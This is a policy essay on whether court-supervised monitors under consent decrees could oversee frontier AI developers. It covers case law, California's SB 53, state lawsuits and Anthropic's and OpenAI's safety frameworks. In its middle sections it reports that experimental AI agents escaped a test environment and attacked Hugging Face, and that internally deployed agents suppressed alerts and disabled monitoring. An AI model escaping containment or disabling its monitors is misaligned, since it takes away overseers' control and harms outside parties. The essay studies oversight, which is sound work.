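# Whether court-supervised monitors could oversee frontier AI developers' safety practices

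## Court monitors and the decisions of frontier AI developers

A consent decree is a settlement that the two sides of a lawsuit negotiate and a judge enters as a court order. The case ends without a trial and the defendant usually admits nothing, but breaching the terms then counts as disobeying the court. A decree that binds an organisation for years often provides for a monitor, an independent person or team that checks and reports on whether the organisation is keeping to the terms. American courts have used monitors for prisons, police departments and technology companies. It is an open question whether a monitor could credibly oversee how frontier developers, the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, train, test and release them.

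Suppose a developer wants to release a model on Friday. A decree requires it to first test whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. On Wednesday the monitor reads the results and notices that staff ran the tests on a version from three weeks earlier, before the last round of training. The developer's engineers think the difference is trivial. The monitor doubts it, and new tests would take until the middle of the following week.

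Much of what happens next depends on choices the lawyers made a year or two earlier: whether the decree specifies which version the developer has to test, whether it lets the monitor see results before a release or only afterwards, and how a disagreement reaches a judge. The monitor's skill matters too, since someone who cannot assess the engineers' answer can only accept it or dispute it without understanding it. Monitors ordinarily report on a company rather than run it. Unless the decree grants stop authority, the power to halt a training run, internal deployment or release, this monitor has two days to persuade the plaintiff's lawyers to ask the judge for an emergency order.

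### How a lawsuit becomes a decree

A judge can supervise a company that seems dangerous only after someone sues it. When public safety is at issue, the plaintiff is usually a state attorney general or a federal agency. The lawsuit then limits what the settlement can include. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court said that a consent decree must resolve a dispute within the court's jurisdiction, fall within the general scope of the case as the parties pleaded it, and further the aims of the law behind the complaint. Within those limits, the parties may agree to more than the judge could have ordered after a trial, which is a large part of why a consent decree appeals to a plaintiff who wants detailed safety duties.

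Once the lawyers have a draft, they submit it to the judge as a proposed judgment. Federal judges ask whether the terms are fair and reasonable and whether they conflict with the public interest, though the wording of this test varies from court to court. The judge then either signs the judgment or sends the parties back to negotiate, but does not rewrite the terms.

The same promises could be made in an ordinary contract, and the difference would matter only if someone broke them. In *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994), two sides settled a federal case, the judge dismissed it, and they then disagreed about what the settlement required. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge had no power to enforce the settlement, because the dismissal order neither reserved that power nor included the settlement's terms. The aggrieved side had to bring a new contract claim, most likely in a state court.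 A decree avoids this through retained jurisdiction, the court's continuing power to interpret, enforce and change its decree.

Under *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County* (1992), a party that wants a federal court to modify a decree over the other side's objection must show a significant change in the facts or the law, and the new terms must fit that change. A developer therefore could not loosen its duties at will. It also could not quickly drop an outdated test unless the plaintiff agreed or the decree already provided for that situation.

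Behind all of this stands contempt, a court's finding that someone disobeyed its order, which allows fines or other compulsion. A judge can, for example, set a fine that grows every day until the company complies. The bar is fairly high. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) the Supreme Court said that civil contempt is inappropriate where there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order forbade the conduct. In the Friday case, a decree that called for "adequate testing" would leave the developer plenty of doubt to point to. One that called for tests on the final version would leave very little. (These are federal rules; state courts, where attorneys general often sue, have their own versions.)

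OpenAI's dealings with California suggest what a court decree could add. The California Attorney General (2025), in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, announced that the office had negotiated concessions from the company, including that "safety will be prioritized". According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, those terms are in a memorandum of understanding between the company and the attorney general. When Bonta went to court over OpenAI's safety practices a year later, he had to file a new lawsuit with new claims. If the 2025 terms had been in a decree and had covered the conduct, he could have gone back to a judge who already had the case.

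### Other outside overseers

Companies under investigation, and some that are not, let in several other kinds of outsider, who are easy to confuse with one another. They differ most in who hires them and who can dismiss them. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though some orders and agreements differ.

| Overseer | Who appoints | Reports to | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court monitor | The judge, or the parties by a method in the decree | The court, the plaintiff or both, as the decree provides | The judge, or the parties by a method in the decree |
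| Special master | The judge | The judge | The judge |
| Assessor under a Federal Trade Commission order | The company, with the Commission's approval | The Commission, often by way of the company | The company, though a successor needs approval |
| Monitor under a deferred prosecution agreement | The Justice Department, from candidates the company proposes | The prosecutors and the company | The Justice Department |
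| Embedded evaluator | The company, by agreement with the evaluator | The company, and the public where the agreement allows | The company |

A special master does part of the judge's work. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal judge appoint one to hold hearings, take evidence and recommend findings, and the judge then decides whether to adopt them. California's courts call the nearest equivalent a referee. A special master mainly resolves disputes, while a monitor mainly finds out what the company is doing, though judges have sometimes appointed special masters to oversee compliance with a decree.

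Assessors work under a different procedure from court monitors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, can settle a case by issuing its own order without a judge. Its privacy and data-security orders typically require the company to hire an outside professional to assess its programme every two years. If the company breaches such an order, the government has to go to court to seek civil penalties. The company can be held in contempt only if the FTC settled the case in court, because the order is then a judge's.

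In a deferred prosecution, prosecutors file a criminal charge and agree to drop it later if the company keeps to the agreement's terms for a set period, sometimes with a monitor inside the company. The case is on a court's docket, as it would be under a decree, but the judge has little say. In *United States v. HSBC Bank* (2017), a trial judge had ordered the release of a monitor's report on the bank's money-laundering controls. The appeals court reversed the order, holding that the judge had no authority to supervise how the agreement was carried out.

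An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to its systems and staff, by agreement rather than court order. Anthropic described its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI named four organisations a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Both companies picked their evaluators and wrote or negotiated the terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised. Before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the company could revoke any authority METR had over it. That is a fair objection to any evaluator who works by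 agreement, even one with good access.

On the Wednesday before the release, the FTC assessor would probably be unaware of the problem and would learn of it months later, at the next assessment. A monitor under a deferred prosecution agreement could call the prosecutors, but their main threat, reviving a criminal charge, is out of proportion to a dispute over one round of tests. The embedded evaluator might well know the most and know it first, and could object in public, but the developer could still release the model. A court monitor could most quickly reach someone with the power to delay the release, though perhaps not in time.

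### What the monitor would oversee

Developers' safety frameworks already contain much of what a decree might require of them. These published policies state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for automating AI research.

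The version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined has two levels. A model reaches "High" in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before deployment. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to deploy the model.

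California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind, but the developer chooses the content. All twelve policies provide for their own revision, and the wording is sometimes loose. The framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes procedures that the company "may utilize", and a judge could not hold the company in contempt for not using them.

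A monitor would first have to follow the decision whether to start a training run, which determines how much computing power the developer commits and what the model can access during training. The developer then has to decide repeatedly whether to continue. Eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include conditions for halting development. Developers can disagree about whether a pause is needed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI had paused some frontier training in August while Anthropic saw no need to. OpenAI attributed that overhead to its new monitoring, so a duty to watch training closely would require significant extra computing.

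Testing provides the evidence for every later decision. Nine frameworks specify when or how often it should happen, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment. Only seven state an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities, and a test that fails to do this can make a dangerous model look safe.

Tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The complaint also alleges that, during training and experiments, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections that it builds into its public models. A decree that applied only once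 a model was released would not have covered any of this. It is also not clear that people were watching. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on instructions in the prompt to restrain them.

Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model, often comes before public release and draws far less attention. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's "High" safeguards apply before the company "deploys" a model, and a decree that used the same word would have to specify whether it covers use by the company's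 own staff.

Release is the decision that outsiders see. Nine frameworks contain conditions for holding back a deployment. The developer decides both when to release a model and which safeguards to release with it. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes Virginia's allegation that Musk's companies stripped industry-standard safeguards from the chatbot Grok and marketed a "spicy mode" to win users. The companies' AI arm says it acted promptly to tighten protections when people misused the tool. The harm in this case differs in kind from the harm from a biological weapon, but a monitor would examine the same sort of decision.

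When something goes wrong, the developer has to decide how fast to investigate, what to shut down and whom to tell. OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face about the July attack, days after it happened. The California complaint states that the company has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses it of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the incident, including detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. A monitor with a standing right to the incident records could settle much of this dispute without needing a new subpoena each time.

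### Whether any frontier developer is under such a decree

As of December 5, 2026, there is no public report of a frontier developer under a court decree that covers how it handles severe risks. Meta comes closest in form, since it has published a safety framework and in August agreed to a consent judgment that provides for an independent auditor. But according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, that judgment concerns teenagers on Facebook and Instagram.

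Several governments have taken legal steps that could lead to a court monitor. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an investigation, which may lead to nothing. Eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Those suits concern ChatGPT's effects on children and other users, while the Virginia and Oregon suits over Grok, filed on November 23, concern sexualized images. Only California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, targets how a developer trains and tests its models, and it asks a judge to order the company to change.

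## Which lawsuits could lead to a safety decree

A monitor depends on a lawsuit, and the legal claim in that lawsuit largely determines which of the company's practices the two sides can later negotiate over. Six kinds of claim could plausibly lead to a decree against a frontier developer. Only SB 53, the California statute, deals specifically with such companies, and it provides for fines rather than supervision.

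| Claim | Who can sue | What the plaintiff must show | Safety practices within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| State consumer-protection law | The state attorney general, and in many states customers too | A deceptive or unfair business practice | Public claims about safety, and the safety of products on sale |
| Public nuisance | Usually the state attorney general | Unreasonable conduct that endangers public health or safety | Potentially anything that endangers outsiders, including work before release |
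| Charity law | The state attorney general | Misuse of a charity's assets or departure from its purpose | Who controls safety decisions, if a charity controls the developer |
| California's SB 53 | The California Attorney General only | A missing or false document, an unreported incident, or a breach of the developer's own safety framework | Testing for severe risks, safeguards, internal use and incident reporting |
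| Federal consumer-protection law | The FTC only | A deceptive or unfair practice affecting commerce | Much the same as state consumer law, but nationwide |
| Private injury claims | The injured person or the family | A defect or carelessness that caused the injury | The features and tests connected to that injury |

### State suits over deception and public danger

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's consumer-protection law. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) mainly concerns ChatGPT as a consumer product. The state alleges that OpenAI advertised the chatbot as safe for families while it encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide, helped mass shooters and collected young children's data without their parents' consent. To prove unfairness, Florida must show that consumers suffered a substantial injury that they could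 not reasonably have avoided and that outweighed any benefits. It can then seek up to $10,000 for each violation that the company knew, or should have known, was unfair or deceptive.

Several of the ten counts go beyond advertising. In the negligence count, Florida alleges that OpenAI failed to test ChatGPT's safety adequately and that Altman personally pushed out GPT-4o without sufficient safety review. In the product liability count, it faults OpenAI for dissolving safety research teams and for releasing the product despite the company's own warnings about human extinction. These short passages make safety testing part of the case. Florida requests more conventional remedies: orders to stop the unlawful practices, rules on children's data, penalties and damages. It doesn't request a monitor, although the usual closing request for any other appropriate relief could cover one.

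Florida's last count is public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that harms the community at large. The remedy is abatement, in which the judge orders the defendant to remove the danger. This could matter a good deal for frontier AI, because a nuisance claim doesn't depend on what a customer read or bought. Consumer law is a poor fit for the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because no advertisement had misled the victim and the public could not use the experimental models involved. California's November suit over the attack asks for abatement.

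Many inquiries never come close to a lawsuit. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* describes a letter that the attorneys general of California and Delaware sent OpenAI in September 2025 about ChatGPT's lack of effective safeguards. A judge can't supervise a company on the basis of such a letter, but the letter can help a state later show that the company knew about a problem.

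### Charity law

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit foundation still controls the business. Attorneys general supervise charities and can sue when a charity's leaders use its assets for something other than its declared purpose. OpenAI's declared purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. An attorney general could argue that reckless training violates that purpose even if it hasn't harmed any customers. This power gave California and Delaware their leverage when they negotiated the company's 2025 commitments.

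Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, made a related argument in federal court. An advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). The judge dismissed the claims without deciding whether OpenAI had misled him, so the case is little help in predicting how an attorney general would fare.

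Charity law has two drawbacks as a way to get a monitor appointed. It cannot be used against Google or xAI, because no charity controls them. And a court applying it would more naturally change who governs the company than specify which version of a model the staff must test.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 comes much closer to the work a monitor would do. Its heaviest duties, including following a published safety framework, apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must cover "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of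 mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so use by the developer's own staff doesn't count, but separate requirements cover internal use. The framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house, and how it manages the risk that the model will get around oversight during internal use. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets.

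Other duties concern what the company tells outsiders. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about following its framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have to qualify on some other ground, such as that the models deceived OpenAI to defeat its monitoring.

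A breach costs at most $1 million, which is small for a company of this size. It is less clear whether the Attorney General could also get an injunction. The penalties section mentions only money, while the whistleblower section expressly lets employees ask for injunctions. A developer would argue that the legislature knew how to provide for injunctions and chose not to here. The state would reply that SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws. It could then plead the breach as an "unlawful" practice under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows injunctions. The state's argument seems stronger, but a judge could reject it.

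Another difficulty, shown by an early dispute under the statute, is that people can disagree about what a developer's own safety framework requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman described as the company's first to reach "high" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required at that level. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company denied any violation. OpenAI said the safeguards applied only to a model that could also operate independently over long periods, and that this one had not shown that ability.

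OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, only proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Whoever is right, OpenAI wrote the rule and then chose the interpretation under which it had complied. A decree that only ordered a developer to follow its own framework would have the same problem, and in a contempt hearing the court would resolve any real ambiguity in the company's favour. The lawyers drafting the decree would need to write out the disputed condition in full, or at least specify who decides what it means.

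### Federal and private suits

The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Anyone can ask it to act, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, did so in October 2024. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) contrasted OpenAI's promise of "safe and beneficial" AI with how opaque its products are. But the agency alone decides whether to bring a case. Its information orders to seven companies in September 2025 concerned chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic followed safety incidents, so they are closer to what a safety decree would cover. To get a court monitor, the FTC would also have to file or settle the case in court rather than issue its own order.

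Private plaintiffs have already asked for a monitor. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, after ChatGPT had discussed methods with him. His parents sued OpenAI, and in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) they ask the court to make the company "submit to quarterly compliance audits by an independent monitor". The request comes last in a list that includes age verification, parental controls and automatic termination of conversations about suicide methods. It is part of their claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. To meet that requirement, the Raines point to Adam's monthly subscription fee.

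The Raines also allege that OpenAI tested GPT-4o by asking one harmful question at a time, and that the model scored 100 percent on refusing to give self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later used multi-turn conversations, the score fell to 73.5 percent. A monitor who checked only whether the company had run its tests would have missed this weakness.

Other families have asked for related orders. Alice Carrier also died by suicide, and in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), her mother seeks damages and an injunction to compel safeguards. According to Faegre Drinker, the parents of a 19-year-old who died of an overdose want the court to stop OpenAI from operating ChatGPT Health until an independent third party has evaluated it. Such an order would be close to a power to block a release, though only for one health product.

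Private suits are an unreliable way to get long-term oversight. A family that sues can settle for money at any point and doesn't have to hold out for audits that would mainly benefit other people. It also has to prove an injury that has already happened, whereas testing AI models for biological weapons risks is meant to prevent harm before anyone is hurt.

### What a judge could approve

None of these claims covers everything that a safety decree might include, so the decree's scope would depend largely on how far a settlement can go beyond the complaint. *Local No. 93* is the main authority on that question in federal court. Black and Hispanic firefighters had sued Cleveland for discrimination, and the city agreed to a decree that reserved some promotions for minority candidates. The firefighters' union argued that federal civil-rights law barred judges from ordering benefits for people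 who had not suffered discrimination, and that the same limit applied to decrees reached by agreement.

The U.S. Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that the union was right about what a judge could order after a trial, but upheld the decree because the duties in a consent decree come from the parties' agreement rather than from the statute behind the lawsuit. A limit on what judges may impose therefore doesn't automatically limit what a defendant may accept. The same reasoning applies to the doubt about injunctions under SB 53. Even if the statute gave a judge no power to impose a monitor, that alone would not stop a developer from agreeing to one.

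The agreement must still fall within the court's jurisdiction and the scope of the pleadings (the two sides' formal statements of the case), be consistent with the law's purpose, and require nothing unlawful. In a concurring opinion, O'Connor (1986) stressed that the holding was narrow, so lawyers shouldn't assume it lets them put anything they like into a decree. The holding is also a federal rule, and Florida filed in a county circuit court, where a judge would apply Florida's own law on settlements.

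Suppose a state sues a developer in federal court for advertising its chatbot as safe when it was harming teenagers. The draft settlement requires the developer to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and to complete a safety review before its own staff use the model. The dispute is real and the court has jurisdiction, but it is harder to show that these terms fall within the scope of the pleadings and serve the purpose of the law the state sued under.

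The duty to test for biological weapons could survive if the state drafted its complaint carefully. If the complaint covered only teenagers and self-harm, the duty would look unrelated to the case. But developers make broader safety claims, and Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and alleges inadequate testing. If a complaint also quoted a developer's published assurances about weapons tests and alleged that they were misleading, a duty to run those tests properly would be an ordinary remedy for deception. The objection that consumer law protects buyers, while a biological attack would harm the general public, has some force, but buyers also have an interest in whether the safety claims made to them are true.

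Internal deployment is harder to reach through a complaint about marketing, because the company isn't selling the model at that stage and an advertisement for a chatbot implies very little about what engineers do with an unreleased system. The state could argue that an unsafe internal model might corrupt the public product, since developers use their models to build the next ones. This is technically plausible but only weakly connected to a marketing complaint. Plaintiffs can often amend a complaint before settling, and the state should use that chance to add a claim that fits internal deployment, such as nuisance or, for California, a violation of SB 53, whose text covers internal use.

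In practice, the judge may hear no one argue that the duties go too far, because both signatories want approval. The objection in *Local No. 93* came from a union that had joined the case. The Meta settlement of August 2026 shows how light the review can be. The states and Meta defended the deal in about a page of their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), published by the Oregon Department of Justice. They cited years of litigation, more than two years of talks involving technical experts, and relief that "directly addresses the violations alleged". They listed the main terms without mentioning the independent auditor. The judge approved the settlement within nine days of the filing, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026).

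### What New Mexico asked for and what other states negotiated

A state that wins at trial doesn't need the company's agreement, but it may get less supervision. New Mexico sued Meta separately over harm to children and asked for a court-appointed Child Safety Monitor. Meta would have paid for the monitor for at least five years, and the monitor could have investigated internal systems, taken confidential reports from employees and published findings (Fortune, 2026). A Meta compliance executive testified that a monitor would only slow the development of new safety features (Salvatore, 2026). The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, also had reservations about the state's requests. He was reluctant to become "a one-person legislature, judge and executive branch enforcer" (News From The States).

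The judgment New Mexico won against Meta, which New Mexico Courts (2026) published in August, orders the company to pay $567 million to abate a public nuisance, on top of $375 million in penalties from a jury. It also imposes new protections for young users, but Meta itself will report on its compliance, in filings to the court and the state twice a year for five years. Judge Biedscheid adopted Meta's own proposals for checking the ages of children around 13, though he called them "far from ideal or sufficient". He wrote that regulatory solutions to that problem belonged to the other branches of government, and that strict barriers at one company would drive users to its competitors.

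Later that month, a large coalition of states settled with Meta in the second week of a federal trial. They obtained the auditor, who will work with a committee of six attorneys general to decide whether Meta is keeping its promises. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) described this as a protection that New Mexico could not get in its court order. The settlement also lasts ten years instead of five. PBS reported that Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico ruling, but a company that has consented to a judgment has little ground for an appeal.

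The comparison is suggestive, but it involves only two cases, with different judges, partly different claims and different stakes. According to Calvert, the four states at trial demanded roughly $200 billion, which gave Meta a strong reason to settle. An attorney general whose only claim was a few SB 53 violations, at $1 million each, would have far less bargaining power to get a monitor.

An AI developer would share Biedscheid's concern about binding one company, since its rivals could release models while it waited for a monitor's review. Meta negotiated a partial solution, under which it will withhold about $5.3 billion unless Google and TikTok adopt similar time limits, night-time blocks and age checks. A judge could hardly have imposed those terms on the states after a trial, but a frontier developer could ask for similar ones in settlement talks.

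## What the decree would require of the developer

A monitor can report a breach only if the decree makes clear what the developer had to do. If the decree required only "reasonable safety," two careful monitors could study the same model and test results and disagree about whether the developer had complied.

### Why the duties have to be definite

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a judge who issues one to give reasons, state the terms specifically and describe the required acts in reasonable detail. The judge must put that description in the order itself rather than refer to "the complaint or other document".

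In *LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out an FTC order because it did not specify what the company had to do. File-sharing software on a computer at LabMD, a medical laboratory, had exposed consumers' personal information. The FTC had ordered the company to maintain a data-security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

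The Eleventh Circuit imagined a contempt hearing in which the FTC complains that LabMD's programme lacks some safeguard, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. The order doesn't settle which expert is right, so the FTC can't prove a violation by the clear and convincing evidence that contempt requires. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, until the judge was in effect managing the business. By contrast, the Eleventh Circuit thought a court could easily enforce a narrow order to stop employees from being able to install unauthorised programs. A monitor could check compliance with that order by trying to install one.

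An order can still be too vague when it uses a more concrete verb. In *Myers v. Stephen F. Austin State University* (2025), a trial judge ordered a university to "preserve" its women's bowling, golf and beach volleyball teams. The Fifth Circuit asked whether the university had to hire a new bowling coach and by what date, and whether it had to enter as many competitions as the year before. It vacated the order, noting that similar orders usually include benchmarks and deadlines. An order to "preserve" a developer's safety team would raise much the same questions about staff and computing power.

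Courts or agencies imposed all of these orders. A judge might tolerate vaguer wording in a consent decree, since the developer helped to write it and could have asked for clearer terms. Relying on that would be risky for the plaintiff, because a developer can still escape contempt by showing a fair ground of doubt about what the decree required, and vague wording weakens the monitor long before anyone asks for a hearing.

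### Four ways to write the duty

Lawyers could write the developer's main duty in at least four ways, and a decree would probably combine several. One is to require a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough.

| Duty | What the monitor would check | How the developer could comply and miss the purpose | How the duty would age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow its own safety framework | Whether its conduct matches the published text | Rewrite the text or choose a lenient reading | It stays current, but may get weaker |
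| Carry out listed steps | Test dates, signatures and records | Run weak tests and file perfect paperwork | Listed tests become too easy or irrelevant |
| Act when a result crosses a threshold | The result and what the developer did next | Test in a way that keeps the result low | The number becomes too strict or too lax |
| Write a safety case | Whether the evidence supports the argument | Write a polished argument around weak evidence | Fairly well, since each model needs a new argument |

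### Adopting the developer's framework

The framework is the obvious place to start, because the developer wrote it and its staff already use it. But the decree can't simply order the company to follow it. In *Scott v. Schedler* (2016), a trial judge had ordered Louisiana's secretary of state to maintain his "policies, procedures, and directives, as revised" on voter registration. The Fifth Circuit vacated the order because it didn't define those policies, even though they were his own and he had listed several of them when he certified compliance with an earlier version of the order. The court relied on a California case in which an order requiring the Los Angeles sheriff's department to follow its own guidelines on force and searches had failed for the same reason.

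The lawyers would therefore need to copy the framework's duties into the decree, and many of those duties are weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of twelve companies for the research organisation SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Researchers scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, recorded the passages that supported the score, and had two colleagues review it. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

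Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 51 percent.

The total scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard. They graded only the published text, not what the companies do. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score of 34 percent does not mean that a judge could enforce about a third of its framework.

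Most companies used wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. A monitor could almost never find a breach of such terms, because a company that promises to consider a pause complies by considering one. Every company also scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept.

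The combined score of 51 percent is more encouraging, because a plaintiff's lawyers could assemble a decree from the industry's best clauses. A developer would struggle to call a clause unworkable when a competitor had already adopted it. The lawyers could borrow the most on governance, where the combined score was 75 percent. The score for risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, was only 28 percent, so they would have to write much of that part themselves.

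### When the company rewrites its framework

Even a strong promise is of limited use if the company can withdraw it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a new version without that commitment. If a decree had required the company to follow its framework "as revised", the monitor would have had to check compliance with the weaker version from that day on.

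Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry.

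Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said so, but conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. A commenter on LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly described the policy as a commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless.

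Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were more sympathetic. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, but they preferred honesty about its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They noted that existing safeguards remained in place. They also wrote that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A decree with the same structure would create the same incentive and add the risk of being held in contempt of court.

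Anthropic may have had good reasons for withdrawing the promise, but its critics are right that outsiders could not rely on it. A decree could have stopped the company from withdrawing it without permission, but might not have secured a pause, because "acceptable" risk is about as hard to enforce as "reasonable" security. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. A decree that copied the whole policy would have included that exception.

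In a later version of the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. To check either promise, a monitor would need to know a good deal about other companies' unreleased models. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* acknowledges that Anthropic will often lack enough information to tell whether such a situation has arisen.

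### Freezing the text or setting a minimum

The simplest protection is to copy the framework's duties into the decree as they stand on a particular date. The company could still publish new versions, but the monitor would keep checking the old text, which would quickly become outdated. Anthropic issued four versions of its framework between February and May 2026, and some of the changes strengthened oversight. In April, for instance, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

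The decree could instead allow only changes that are at least as protective as the original, but it can be hard to tell which changes qualify. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six, after completing a round three days late. It argued that the shorter interval had made its teams test often at the expense of testing well. One monitor could call that change a weakening and another an improvement, and the judge would face the same problem as with the two disagreeing experts in *LabMD*.

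A decree could avoid most of these arguments by listing the changes the developer may make alone, such as adding a test, shortening a deadline or lowering the score that triggers a safeguard. For any other change, the old duty would stay in force until the plaintiff agreed in writing or the judge modified the decree. The developer would sometimes have to run an outdated test for a few more months. That seems reasonable, provided the plaintiff has someone who understands the requests and answers them promptly.

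### Steps, thresholds and safety cases

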